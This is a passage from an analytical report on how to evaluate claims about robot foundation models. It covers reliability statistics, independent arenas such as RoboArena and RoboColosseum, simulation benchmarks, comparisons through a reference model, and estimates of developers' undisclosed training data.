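| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | Practically zero | About 1 in 70 million |

The rule of three assumes that the developer didn't choose the run for its length. Generalist doesn't say how many runs it attempted. A robot that fails 3% of the time folds 86 shirts in a row on about 7% of attempts, so ten attempts give a 53% chance of at least one such run. The company could also leave the robot folding and publish the longest stretch between failures. At the same 3% failure rate, a run of 86 would take about 420 shirts on average, or seven hours at a minute per shirt. The true failure rate for T-shirts could therefore be a little above the 3.5% limit.

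Selection can't explain the block run in the same way. Even a robot that fails on 1% of blocks would need, on average, tens of millions of attempts to pack 1,800 in a row without a failure. The box run is an intermediate case. It suggests that the true success rate for boxes is somewhat above 99%, or that Generalist showed one of its better runs.

Generalist describes the runs as "without intervention", so the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often a person had to step in. A badly folded shirt that nobody corrected might not have ended the run or counted as a failure. The video plays at 50 times real speed, so viewers would struggle to judge the folds themselves.

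### Toyota's attempt at a fair test

Toyota Research Institute has shown how much testing it takes to compare robot policies properly. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot foundation model fine-tuned for a task outperforms a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy got 50 trials per real task in each set of conditions, and usually 200 per simulated task.

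For every real trial, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid picture of the intended starting scene. Each policy then ran once from that scene, in random order. The evaluator restored the scene after each run and didn't know which policy was running. Because the policies ran in turn, a change in the lighting was unlikely to favor one of them. The team also aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, since a task that every policy passes or fails doesn't show how they differ.

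Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, a total that included some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases and with individual answers in 6.3%. Errors of that size hardly matter when two robots score 50% and 80%, but they could create or erase a difference between 98% and 99%.

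On average across tasks, the fine-tuned foundation model beat the policies trained from scratch. The difference was clearest in setting a breakfast table, which the foundation model sometimes completed and the policy trained from scratch never did. Even when fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations, the foundation model got further through this task than the policy trained from scratch.

The results for individual tasks were much less clear. On tasks included in the broad training, and in ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned model was distinguishably better on two of three real tasks and only three of 16 simulated ones. Some of the true differences were presumably small, but the simulated tasks had about 200 trials per policy. If 200 trials often can't distinguish two policies on one task, an improvement that a developer reports from 20 trials deserves little weight unless it is very large.

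Barreiros and colleagues calculate that 50 trials generally leave an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Their paper also shows how scoring rules can change a result. When the robot had to turn a mug the right way up, it unexpectedly succeeded more often in reality than in simulation. In real trials, the evaluator decided when to stop, whereas the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation.

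The study has weaknesses, which the team discloses. It tested particular trained policies, and repeating the training with the same data could have produced better or worse ones. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had distorted some of the training data. It couldn't repeat all the real trials, so it checked the effect on a smaller set of simulated tasks, where the error made little difference in ordinary conditions. Outsiders can redo the statistics, because the accompanying dataset, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models*, records the outcome of each trial.

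Companies rarely need an evaluation this elaborate to show that a new model works, but they do need something like it to show that the model is slightly better than another.

### Figure's parcels

Figure's hour-long parcel video passes several checks that short clips fail. A humanoid robot picks up packages from one conveyor belt, turns them barcode down and puts them on another. Rivière and Denain describe the video as uncut. The robot occasionally struggled but recovered without long interruptions. An hour of continuous work makes failures hard to hide, and the conveyor removes the need to reset the scene.

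Figure's *Scaling Helix* advertises about 95% of barcodes correctly placed and 4.05 seconds per package, but its detailed results describe no version of the policy that achieved both. The version that placed 94.4% of barcodes correctly took 4.31 seconds per package. A larger version took 4.05 seconds, with an accuracy that Figure gives only as above 92%. The difference between the versions is modest.

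Even at a 95% success rate, a robot that handles a package every 4.05 seconds would misplace about 44 barcodes an hour. A viewer watching for dropped packages and long pauses could miss most of these errors. Figure had also recorded 60 hours of demonstrations for this one job, and Rivière and Denain saw no evidence that the robot could handle other types or sizes of package.

In May 2026 Figure went further and broadcast the work live. According to *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages*, the company planned an eight-hour demonstration. It ran past that, and Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run* puts the company's final total at about 250,000 packages over 200 hours, with three robots working in shifts. A live broadcast with a planned length is much stronger evidence than a recording, because the company can't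 edit it or choose to publish only a good run. A broadcast doesn't rule out remote steering, though, and TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that not everyone was convinced the stream was fully real.

The broadcast also showed why the definition of failure matters. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, as saying that the robots had sorted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures". If Adcock meant that no package was mishandled, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1 in 10,000. But the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw misplaced barcodes and a parcel that a robot had knocked off. The claim makes more sense if a failure means a robot breaking down or stopping. In that case, the run is good evidence of endurance, but observers would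 still need a count of misplaced barcodes to judge accuracy.

### Epoch AI's readiness grades

Rivière and Denain judged how well robots could do 14 tasks, using public evidence of very uneven quality. They defined each task, then looked for the best robot at it, whatever its shape. They examined that robot's reliability, its speed compared with a person, its cost and its ability to cope with new surroundings and objects, which they call transfer. They gave each task one of five grades.

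| Grade | What it requires | Tasks with this grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
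| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of work | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Picking varied items in warehouses; maneuvering underwater |

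A written definition of a task makes it harder to mistake a striking video of one part for the whole. Tesla's Optimus, for example, picked up a trash bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin. Rivière and Denain's definition also required the robot to take the bag out of an indoor bin, close it and carry it outside. Optimus had not shown any of those steps, so Rivière and Denain placed the task in the second-lowest grade.

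Rivière and Denain graded parcel sorting "Validated in lab" because Figure's hour of footage showed good reliability, but they knew of no real-world deployment. They gave laundry folding the same grade on broader evidence. Physical Intelligence had reported success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its π0.6 model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. DYNA Robotics was already folding towels for commercial customers, but towels are too uniform to show that a robot can handle a household's clothes. The task definition was also fairly lenient, since it allowed the robot to take ten times as long as a person and excluded garments that need unbuttoning.

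The grades can't rank companies, because they describe the best evidence for each task, and much of that evidence is the developers' own videos and success rates. The grades are more useful for tracking a task over time, since the definition stays the same when a new robot appears.

The report's main finding was that developers rarely demonstrated transfer. Most had fine-tuned a robot on one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume it would work elsewhere unless the developer showed that it did. Among household tasks, the only exceptions were laundry and bedroom tidying. Missing evidence of transfer matters less in a warehouse, which a company can arrange around its robots, than in homes, where the furniture and objects keep changing.

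Later results in 2026 have made parts of this assessment out of date, including its estimate of parcel-sorting speed. Rivière and Denain judged that Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker. In a ten-hour contest in May, one of Figure's newer robots sorted 12,732 packages and an intern sorted 12,924, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. That is an average of 2.83 seconds per package for the robot and 2.79 for the intern.

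Not all of that change came from a faster robot. At the 4.05 seconds per package that Figure had advertised earlier, the old robot would have been only about 1.5 times slower than this intern. Either Rivière and Denain assumed a much faster worker, or the robot in the video was slower than Figure's average. Seconds per package is a better measure for tracking speed because it doesn't depend on which human the robot is compared with. The grade probably still stands on this evidence, because the livestream at Figure's headquarters and the contest were both company tests, not pilot deployments.

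Laundry has a stronger case for promotion. Two weeks after the Epoch report, Physical Intelligence described a robot folding laundry at a working business, Sea Breeze Cleaners, in partnership with Weave Robotics. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot ran autonomously 92% of the time. If it handles ordinary mixed clothing, this work meets the definition of a pilot deployment. At that rate, the robot would not be running autonomously for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so the laundry would still need someone available to help.

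The finding on transfer also needs updating. Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes is a much larger demonstration of transfer than anything Rivière and Denain had for household chores. The robot succeeded in a little over half of the trials, well below the rates developers report for tasks in familiar settings. Developers can now show that a robot works in a home it has never entered, but buyers still have no good reason to expect it to work there reliably.

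## Independent tests and comparison through a shared reference model

Several groups run rival models on the same robots and tasks and publish rankings, so outsiders don't have to rely on developers' own tests for every model. These groups mostly rank models that anyone can download, so Figure's and Generalist's are missing. If a developer has tested a missing model against one that others have also tested, outsiders can still estimate how it compares with the ranked models.

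### RoboArena

RoboArena adapts the method of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe how they set it up at seven universities. All seven used the same hardware, called DROID: one robot arm with a two-finger gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot. The volunteers chose the scenes and tasks themselves. Each comparison has four steps:

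1. A volunteer requests two policies, and a central server picks them at random. The volunteer receives their network addresses but not their names.
2. The volunteer arranges some objects in front of the robot and types an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy until it finishes or runs out of time. The volunteer then puts everything back and runs the other policy.
4. The volunteer scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress, records which policy did better and explains the choice in writing.

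Volunteers regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently.

A rating model turns these preferences into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer finds the policy strengths that best fit all the recorded preferences. The model can rank two policies that were never compared directly if a chain of comparisons with other policies connects them.

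The basic model ignores the task, although a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model by assuming that tasks fall into a few hidden groups. They use only the preferences to estimate how hard each group is and how well each policy suits it.

To check the result, the volunteers also ran the other five policies after each of 612 comparisons, so all seven policies attempted every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the pairs alone was closer to the ranking from all the trials than was the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the pairs came from the same sessions as the full set of trials, so the match doesn't show that other volunteers with other tasks would reach the same order.

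Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 RoboArena sessions by July 2026, more than six times the original number.

Teams run comparisons partly to get their own policies tested, since each comparison a team completes earns it one credit, which it can use to have its policy compared with another. In June 2026, Pertsch announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen evidence of manipulation over the previous few weeks. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams had volunteered to assess policies but often didn't complete all the evaluations assigned to them.

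Unfinished comparisons distort a ranking if teams abandon them selectively. Suppose a policy would win half its comparisons, but its team drops half of those it is losing. Of every 100 comparisons, 75 remain, and the policy has won 50 of them, so its win rate appears to be 67%. Hiding the policies' names makes selective dropping harder, but a team might recognize its own policy by the way it moves, or could see when someone is using the policy because the team runs the server that hosts it.

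The maintainers changed their procedures, and the leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons. One marked policy came from Spirit, a Chinese startup whose open model was competing for first place. The marks show which ranks to doubt, but those ranks remain uncertain without more comparisons. *It Can Think* doesn't report how much the episode changed any policy's rank. Atreya and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they had not tested how well RoboArena would withstand dishonest evaluators.

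### Paid evaluators and fixed tasks

Another project avoids the problem by paying its evaluators. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators, who made 5,699 blind comparisons in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They compared five robot foundation models and three general-purpose language models. None of the eight had been trained on the specific task.

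All eight models did badly in absolute terms, so a high rank in such a test means only that a model failed less often than the others. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which included stacking objects and opening things. The success rate fell from 31% on tasks that people rated easy to 0.4% on the hardest.

The language models did surprisingly well against the robot foundation models. In 901 comparisons between one of each, the language model got further in 394, the robot model got further in 265, and 242 were ties.

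The order of the models was only partly stable. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the models separately in each. On two of the robots, the two rankings agreed on roughly 85% of model pairs. On the third, a cheap arm called SO-101, they agreed on 59%, when chance would give 50%. Reproducing 90% of the final order took about 1,100 comparisons on average, far more than the 100 that were enough for RoboArena's seven policies on one type of arm.

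Paying evaluators doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Several of the researchers also built MolmoAct2, which scored highest of the five robot models in all six categories. The evaluators didn't know which model they were watching, so they could hardly favor it. But the training data for two of the robots came from the MolmoAct2 project, and this may have helped MolmoAct2.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a test with fixed tasks. They fine-tuned each robot model on the same 100 demonstrations per task, then gave it 25 trials on each of five tasks per robot. These success rates come close to being comparable results, which are rare in robotics:

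| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (cheap single arm) | 78% | 82% | 59% | 40% | 37% |
| Franka (research arm) | 84% | 42% | 54% | 16% | 41% |
| YAM (two arms) | 94% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in 2025, did best on two of the four robots. On the Franka arm, it ranked last of the five models without fine-tuning and first after fine-tuning. The two tests used different tasks and starting versions of the models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole reversal. But a buyer who planned to fine-tune a model would have chosen badly by relying on the first ranking.

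Other groups also use fixed tasks on real robots. *RoboDojo* tested ten policies on the same 18 tasks and compared them with expert operators doing those tasks by teleoperation. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a large-scale real-robot test from the company Dexmal and Hugging Face.

A fixed test is better than an arena for measuring progress over time. An arena rating is relative, so a policy's rating can fall because better rivals have joined. The mix of tasks in an arena also keeps changing. If success on the same 18 tasks rises from 40% to 60%, robots have become better at those tasks. However, developers can practice the tasks in a fixed test, and the improvement may not extend to other tasks.

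### Tests in simulation

Simulated tests are much cheaper, but they help only if policies that do well in simulation also do well in reality. Researchers usually check this with two correlation measures, where 1 means perfect agreement. Spearman's ρ compares only the order of the policies, while Pearson's r also depends on the gaps between their scores.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a short video of a real room into a virtual copy. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's RoboLab-120, which has 120 tabletop tasks, mostly picking things up and placing them. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 230,000 virtual indoor scenes and eight types of task, including opening doors and drawers. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video of what would happen next.

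| Test | Agreement with tests on real robots |
|---|---|
| PolaRiS | r = 0.9 on average across six matched scenes, and 0.81 in the worst; r = 0.98 with RoboArena |
| RoboLab-120 | ρ = 1.00 and r = 0.68 with RoboArena |
| MolmoSpaces | ρ = 0.98 and r = 0.96 |
| RoboWorld | ρ = 0.97 and r = 0.99 with RoboArena |

Some of these impressive figures rest on very few policies. Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab-120 with RoboArena on four: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and one based on PaliGemma, an older image-and-text model. Four policies can finish in 24 orders, so two rankings would match perfectly by luck about 4% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested PolaRiS on the same four types, so the two results are not fully independent. *RoboWorld* used eight policies, so its match is harder to attribute to luck.

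PolaRiS also requires more access than a real test does. Rankings in its virtual rooms were unreliable for policies trained only on real images, so Jain and colleagues first fine-tuned each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations. An outsider can't fine-tune a model whose developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service.

RoboLab-120 has the clearest record of recent progress. The best policy in the April 2026 paper, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of trials. On the leaderboard that Nvidia showed in early December, AMP1 led with 86%, followed by SenseNova-RoboRSI with 57% and Lakeside with 51%. Nvidia's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which had led earlier in the year, was eighth with 37%.

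Tripling the best score in eight months is fast progress, but the check against RoboArena covered only policies that scored 28% or less. AMP1 is also a different kind of system, in which a language model acts as an agent, and it used depth images that π0.5 did not have. Its lead is good evidence that it can plan and carry out tabletop tasks in simulation, but it would have to be tested on a real arm to show that the lead carries over. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their test leaves out cloth, cables and bags, so it does not measure skills such as folding laundry.

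The leaderboards also had different top models when It Can Think compared RoboArena, RoboLab-120 and MolmoSpaces in 2026. Older models, especially π0.5, stayed near the top longer than old language models do, which It Can Think attributes partly to their training data.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Such a score depends heavily on the software between the language model and the robot. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. The 61% therefore measures the model and control method together, and can't be compared with Figure's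 success rate in real homes.

### Whose models are missing

RoboArena allows companies to enter closed models. Each team hosts its own policy, so the robot sends camera images to the team's server and receives movement commands in return. A developer could therefore get an independent result without sharing its weights or revealing how its model works.

But many leading developers are absent from the public rankings. Neither the RoboLab-120 leaderboard nor RoboColosseum lists Figure's Helix, Generalist's GEN models, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics or anything from Tesla. Physical Intelligence appears only through older models such as π0.5, not π0.7.

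A model's absence from the rankings is weak evidence that it is bad. Figure builds its models for its own humanoid, and adapting one to a single arm on a table would take work and might not show it at its best. Other companies may want to avoid bad publicity if they lose. The first-place model is therefore only the best of those that entered, and a closed model might be better.

One rating covers the missing companies. Humanoid.guide's *We just launched the first independent benchmark and rating system* (2026) announces scores for 40 models, including ones from Tesla, Figure and Google DeepMind. But Humanoid.guide bases the scores on published specifications, disclosed test data, research papers, demonstrations and market feedback, and describes no robot tests of its own. Exaggerated company announcements could therefore inflate the scores.

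### Linking results through a reference model

Suppose two companies have each compared their own closed model with π0.5, but never with each other's. An outsider can use π0.5 as a reference model to estimate how the two closed models compare. In the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that beats the reference with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) of winning, and dividing one policy's odds by another's gives the first policy's odds of beating the second.

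If A beats the reference 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If B beats the reference 60% of the time, its odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A's odds against B are then 2.33/1.5, or 1.56, which is a win rate of 1.56/2.56, or about 61%.

The linked estimate is less certain than a direct one because it combines the errors of two tests. If each company ran 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A against B would run from about 46% to 74%, so B could still be the better model. Each company would need to run about 200 comparisons for the whole interval to be just above 50%. A direct test could achieve the same result with 100 comparisons in total, instead of 400.

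A similar calculation works for success rates, which developers usually publish instead of win rates. Suppose A succeeds 80% of the time on one company's task and the reference succeeds 60%. On another company's harder task, B succeeds 40% of the time and the reference 25%. A's odds of success are 2.67 times the reference's, and B's are twice the reference's. A's odds should therefore be about 1.33 times B's on the same task, so if B succeeded half the time, A would succeed about 57% of the time.

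This calculation uses the Rasch model, which Nguyen and colleagues also use for their ratings. The model can link tasks of different difficulty, but it assumes that a harder task is harder for every policy to the same degree. That assumption is often false in robotics. In the fixed-task test on the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88% of trials.

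π0.5 managed 80% on the drawer and 76% on the marker. If one company had tested LingBot against π0.5 on drawers, and another had tested MolmoAct2 against π0.5 on markers, both challengers would have beaten the reference. An outsider who linked the results would learn nothing useful about how the two compare on either task. Links are much safer when both companies used the same tasks, or a large and similar mix of them.

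A badly tuned reference model can reverse the result even when the tasks match. Suppose B's developer spends little effort on fine-tuning π0.5, so B beats it 80% of the time instead of 60%. B's odds rise from 1.5 to 4, and the estimate for A against B drops from 61% to 37%, though neither A nor B has changed. Developers have an incentive to tune their own model more carefully than a rival's, so a comparison through the reference is more credible if they publish how they trained the reference, or if a neutral group has tested the reference on the same task.

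Links also fail when a test is too easy. If A wins 99 of 100 comparisons against the reference and B wins 97, the formula gives A about a 75% chance of beating B. If A had lost one more comparison and B one fewer, it would give 50%, so the test can't support such a large difference.

The same happens with success rates. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all the policies they tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated test, even though their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends adding new tasks and retiring outdated ones to prevent this, but outsiders then need some tasks to stay unchanged so they can compare old scores with new ones.

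A skilled person could serve as the reference instead of a model, but human references need as much standardizing as models do. *RoboDojo*'s operators each had more than 1,500 hours of teleoperation experience, whereas the operators in Physical Intelligence's test of π0.7 were new to folding shirts with that robot, so matching them may have been easier.

### Generalist's boxes

Generalist's box-folding comparison links its GEN models to Physical Intelligence's π0. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. By these figures, GEN-1 is about 2.8 times as fast as π0 at this task.

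The identical boxes make this better evidence than most comparisons between companies. Generalist also states that it measured the time from the first touch intended to fold the box until the fold was complete. This excludes the time spent fetching a box or putting it away, so the figures don't show how many boxes either robot could finish in an hour.

π0 is a weak reference for speed, however. It dates from 2024, and a policy that imitates teleoperated demonstrations tends to move at the pace of its operators. Generalist trained GEN-1 to go faster than its demonstrations by learning from experience. For a newer Physical Intelligence model, π\*0.6, Generalist gives a similar time of about 34 seconds, but on a different box. The comparison shows that GEN-1 is much faster than an older rival. It can't establish a lead over π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in the same month as GEN-1.

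An outsider also cannot safely use π0 to compare GEN-1 with another company's robot. If a startup announced that its robot folds boxes twice as fast as π0, simple division would make GEN-1 1.4 times as fast as that robot. The estimate would hold only if the startup used the same box, started and stopped the clock at the same moments and ran an equally well-tuned version of π0. It would also ignore reliability. Generalist reports box-folding success rates of 99% for GEN-1 and 81% for GEN-0, but its speed comparison gives none for π0.

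### Testing through an API

Outsiders could measure some closed models directly by paying for access. A customer of Physical Intelligence's API could fine-tune one of the company's latest models and the open-weight π0.5 on the same recordings. A blind test that alternated between the two would show how much the company's models have improved since 2025. It would also let outsiders compare the newer model indirectly with every model ranked against π0.5.

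The fixed tasks from RoboColosseum would be a good starting point, because Nguyen and colleagues are releasing the demonstrations. A tester with a matching robot could upload the 100 demonstrations for a task and run 25 trials each of the API model and π0.5. If π0.5 scored close to its published rate, the tester would have some evidence that the setup was similar enough to compare the new model with the other four models as well.

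Such a test would measure only how well the model learns a task from new data, which may differ from how well it performs without any. Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind the API rapidly, so a tester should record the date and model version. Even then, the tester may be unable to repeat the test later. Network problems affected some early users, and a delay between camera and server could make a good policy look clumsy. The customer also can't find out how much data the model was trained on.

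Access is also limited, because the waitlist lets Physical Intelligence decide who tests its models. The announcement describes what partners have built, such as a robot that smooths machine parts after four days of work with the API, but gives no benchmark scores or information about whether customers may publish their results. Some software companies' contracts forbid publishing test results, so a tester should get written permission before spending weeks on trials.

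## Estimating the size of undisclosed training data

Outsiders can't measure the size of a developer's training data by testing its model, so they have to estimate it from other evidence, such as the developer's earlier totals, how quickly it adds recordings, what it pays for them and how many robots it uses to collect them. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but they can still reveal large differences between companies, because published totals range from about 500 hours to more than 500,000.

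### Units and published totals

A data hour is one hour of recorded activity. Developers also count episodes (recordings of a single attempt at a task), time steps, images, video clips and scenes, so the same dataset can look small in one unit and large in another. For example, Hugging Face's 131 hours of shirt recordings contain 5,688 episodes, about 14 million time steps and, with three cameras, about 42 million images.

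Converting episodes to hours requires their average length, which varies a lot between datasets. Hugging Face's episodes lasted 83 seconds on average. DROID, an open dataset recorded with the same kind of robot arm that RoboArena uses, has about 76,000 episodes in 350 hours, or 17 seconds each. A million episodes would come to about 4,600 hours at DROID's average length and 23,000 at Hugging Face's.

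Tokens are even harder to convert. Software divides text, images or movements into tokens before a model processes them, and the number of tokens per hour depends on the cameras, the sampling rate and the model's design. Some developers also use more than one unit for the same data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the dataset's size in hours, but its formula for predicting performance uses the number of "action trajectories". The announcement doesn't state how many trajectories make up an hour, so outsiders can't use the 270,000 hours in the formula.

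According to the same announcement, Generalist could process 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, per day of training. Readers could mistake this rate for the speed of data collection. At that rate, one pass through all 270,000 hours would take four and a half days. Developers often train on the same recordings many times, so readers can't work out how much data Generalist had from the eight months it spent training GEN-1.5.

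An observer also needs to know whether a total includes all the data collected or only the data accepted for training, and the accepted share can change over time. Figure discards near-duplicates, so its accepted share may fall as Index grows, because a new video of someone washing dishes becomes more likely to resemble one the company already has.

Finally, an hour of training data can come from a robot or a person. Generalist originally described GEN-0's data as "real-world manipulation trajectories", mentioned thousands of "data collection devices and robots", and compared the total with those of large robot datasets. A reader could easily have concluded that much of the data came from robots. Five months later, Generalist said it had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data.

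The table lists published amounts in their original units. Open X-Embodiment contains data that Google DeepMind and many academic laboratories pooled in 2023. AgiBot World is an open dataset from AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots.

| Dataset or model | Published amount | Source of the recordings | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | More than 1 million episodes | 22 types of robot | Released data |
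| π0 (2024) | About 10,000 hours | Robots | Training data |
| Helix (February 2025) | About 500 hours | Teleoperated robots | Training data |
| π0.5 (2025) | About 400 hours | Mobile robots in about 100 homes | One part of the training data |
| AgiBot World (2025) | 2,976 hours, in about 1 million episodes | Teleoperated robots | Released data |
| RynnVLA-001 (2025) | 12 million video clips | People | Training data |
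| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 hours | People wearing devices | Training data |
| EgoScale (2026) | 20,854 hours | People, filmed from their own viewpoint | Training data |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | More than 500,000 hours | People wearing devices | Training data |
| Index (August 2026) | 16 million videos | People filming their own work | Uploads before filtering |

GEN-1's total is 50 times π0's, but the ratio compares hours of data from people with hours of data from robots, and nobody has established how many hours of one are worth an hour of the other. The 400 hours reported for π0.5 cover only the recordings from mobile robots. Mistaking them for the whole dataset would make it seem that Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on far less data than π0.

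### Extrapolating from earlier totals

Generalist is the easiest company to estimate because it published two totals, for GEN-0 and GEN-1, before it stopped. The simplest assumption is that it kept adding the same number of hours each month. It added 230,000 hours in the five months between those models, or 46,000 a month, so it would have had about 684,000 by August, when it introduced GEN-1.5. The dataset may instead have grown by a steady percentage. It grew by a factor of 1.85 in five months, so four more months at the same percentage rate would give

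500,000 × 1.85^(4/5) ≈ 820,000 hours

These figures count whole months, because Generalist dates its announcements only by month. If it announced GEN-1 in early April and GEN-1.5 in late August, the gap was nearly five months. The two estimates would then rise to about 720,000 and 900,000.

A third number from Generalist supports the lower estimate. In November 2025, Generalist said it was collecting more than 10,000 new hours a week and that the pace was accelerating. At exactly 10,000 a week, it would have added about 217,000 hours by April and reached 487,000, very close to the total it announced. If the dataset had instead grown at a constant percentage rate between the two totals, Generalist would have been collecting only about 7,700 hours a week in November, which contradicts its statement.

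But the April total might have been well above 500,000 hours, since Generalist said only that it was "over half a million". If the company was adding 10,000 hours a week in November, or 3.7% of its dataset, and kept growing by 3.7% a week, it would have had about 600,000 hours in April and 1.1 million in August. This seems unlikely, because a company with 600,000 hours would probably have advertised that number. Generalist also gave no total for GEN-1.5, which is a small reason to doubt very fast growth. About 700,000 hours is a sensible central estimate for August, with 900,000 quite possible and more than 1.1 million surprising.

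Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes for GEN-1.5, but that count can't establish the size of the dataset because Generalist doesn't define a scene. The search covered about 32,000 hours if a scene lasts one minute and about 1.9 million if it lasts an hour. If the scenes made up a dataset of 700,000 hours, they would average about 22 minutes each, which is possible.

The search may also have covered only part of the dataset. The search tool Generalist showed with GEN-0 covered less than 1% of the data. The scene count is therefore consistent with almost any plausible total, so it is a weak check on the estimate.

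The last published total is a reasonable lower limit on what a company holds, unless it has discarded old recordings. Extrapolation can't supply an upper limit, because the company may have opened new collection sites or bought a large dataset. The error in extrapolation also grows quickly over time. Estimates from the two growth assumptions differ by about 135,000 hours for August, but by roughly 430,000 hours for December 2026 (870,000 versus 1.3 million).

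A developer could inflate extrapolations of its dataset's size by changing what it counts. If the first total included only accepted hours and the second included all recorded hours, the dataset would appear to have grown faster than it did. An observer who extended that trend would then overestimate every later total.

### Multiplying an upload rate

An upload rate can stand in for the total that Figure didn't give for Index. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the 30 minutes of video per second that it reported in August make 43,200 hours a day. (The same announcement mentions 4.9 years of work a day, which is the same amount in a different unit.)

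Dividing the upload rate by the number of users is a quick way to check whether the rate is believable. At 43,200 hours a day, Figure would receive about 302,000 hours a week. It reported 44,000 weekly active users, so each would have to upload an average of 6.9 hours a week, or about an hour a day. That seems reasonable for people earning money by filming chores. If the average had been 70 hours a week, either the rate or the user count would have been wrong.

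Reports from September conflict on the rate. The technology journalist John Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, put it at roughly 55 minutes of video a second. In another summary of the same Forbes article, posted the same day, he put it at about 35. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported that the rate was 81 minutes a second by early November.

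| Date in 2026 | Minutes of video per second | Hours per day | Weekly users | Hours per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | 30 | 43,200 | 44,000 | 6.9 |
| September, lower report | 35 | 50,400 | 115,000 | 3.1 |
| September, higher report | 55 | 79,200 | 115,000 | 4.8 |
| Early November | 81 | 116,640 | 210,000 | 3.9 |

The lower September figure, 35 minutes, has better support because 腾讯科技 also gives it and attributes it to Figure's launch of Helix 2.5 on September 17. The 55 could be a mistake or an update from the following days. Both figures give believable hours per user, so that check can't settle the question. The November rate can't either, because steady growth from 30 to 81 would have reached about 41 to 48 in the second half of September, between the two figures. It makes sense to use 35 for the launch date and treat 55 as a high alternative.

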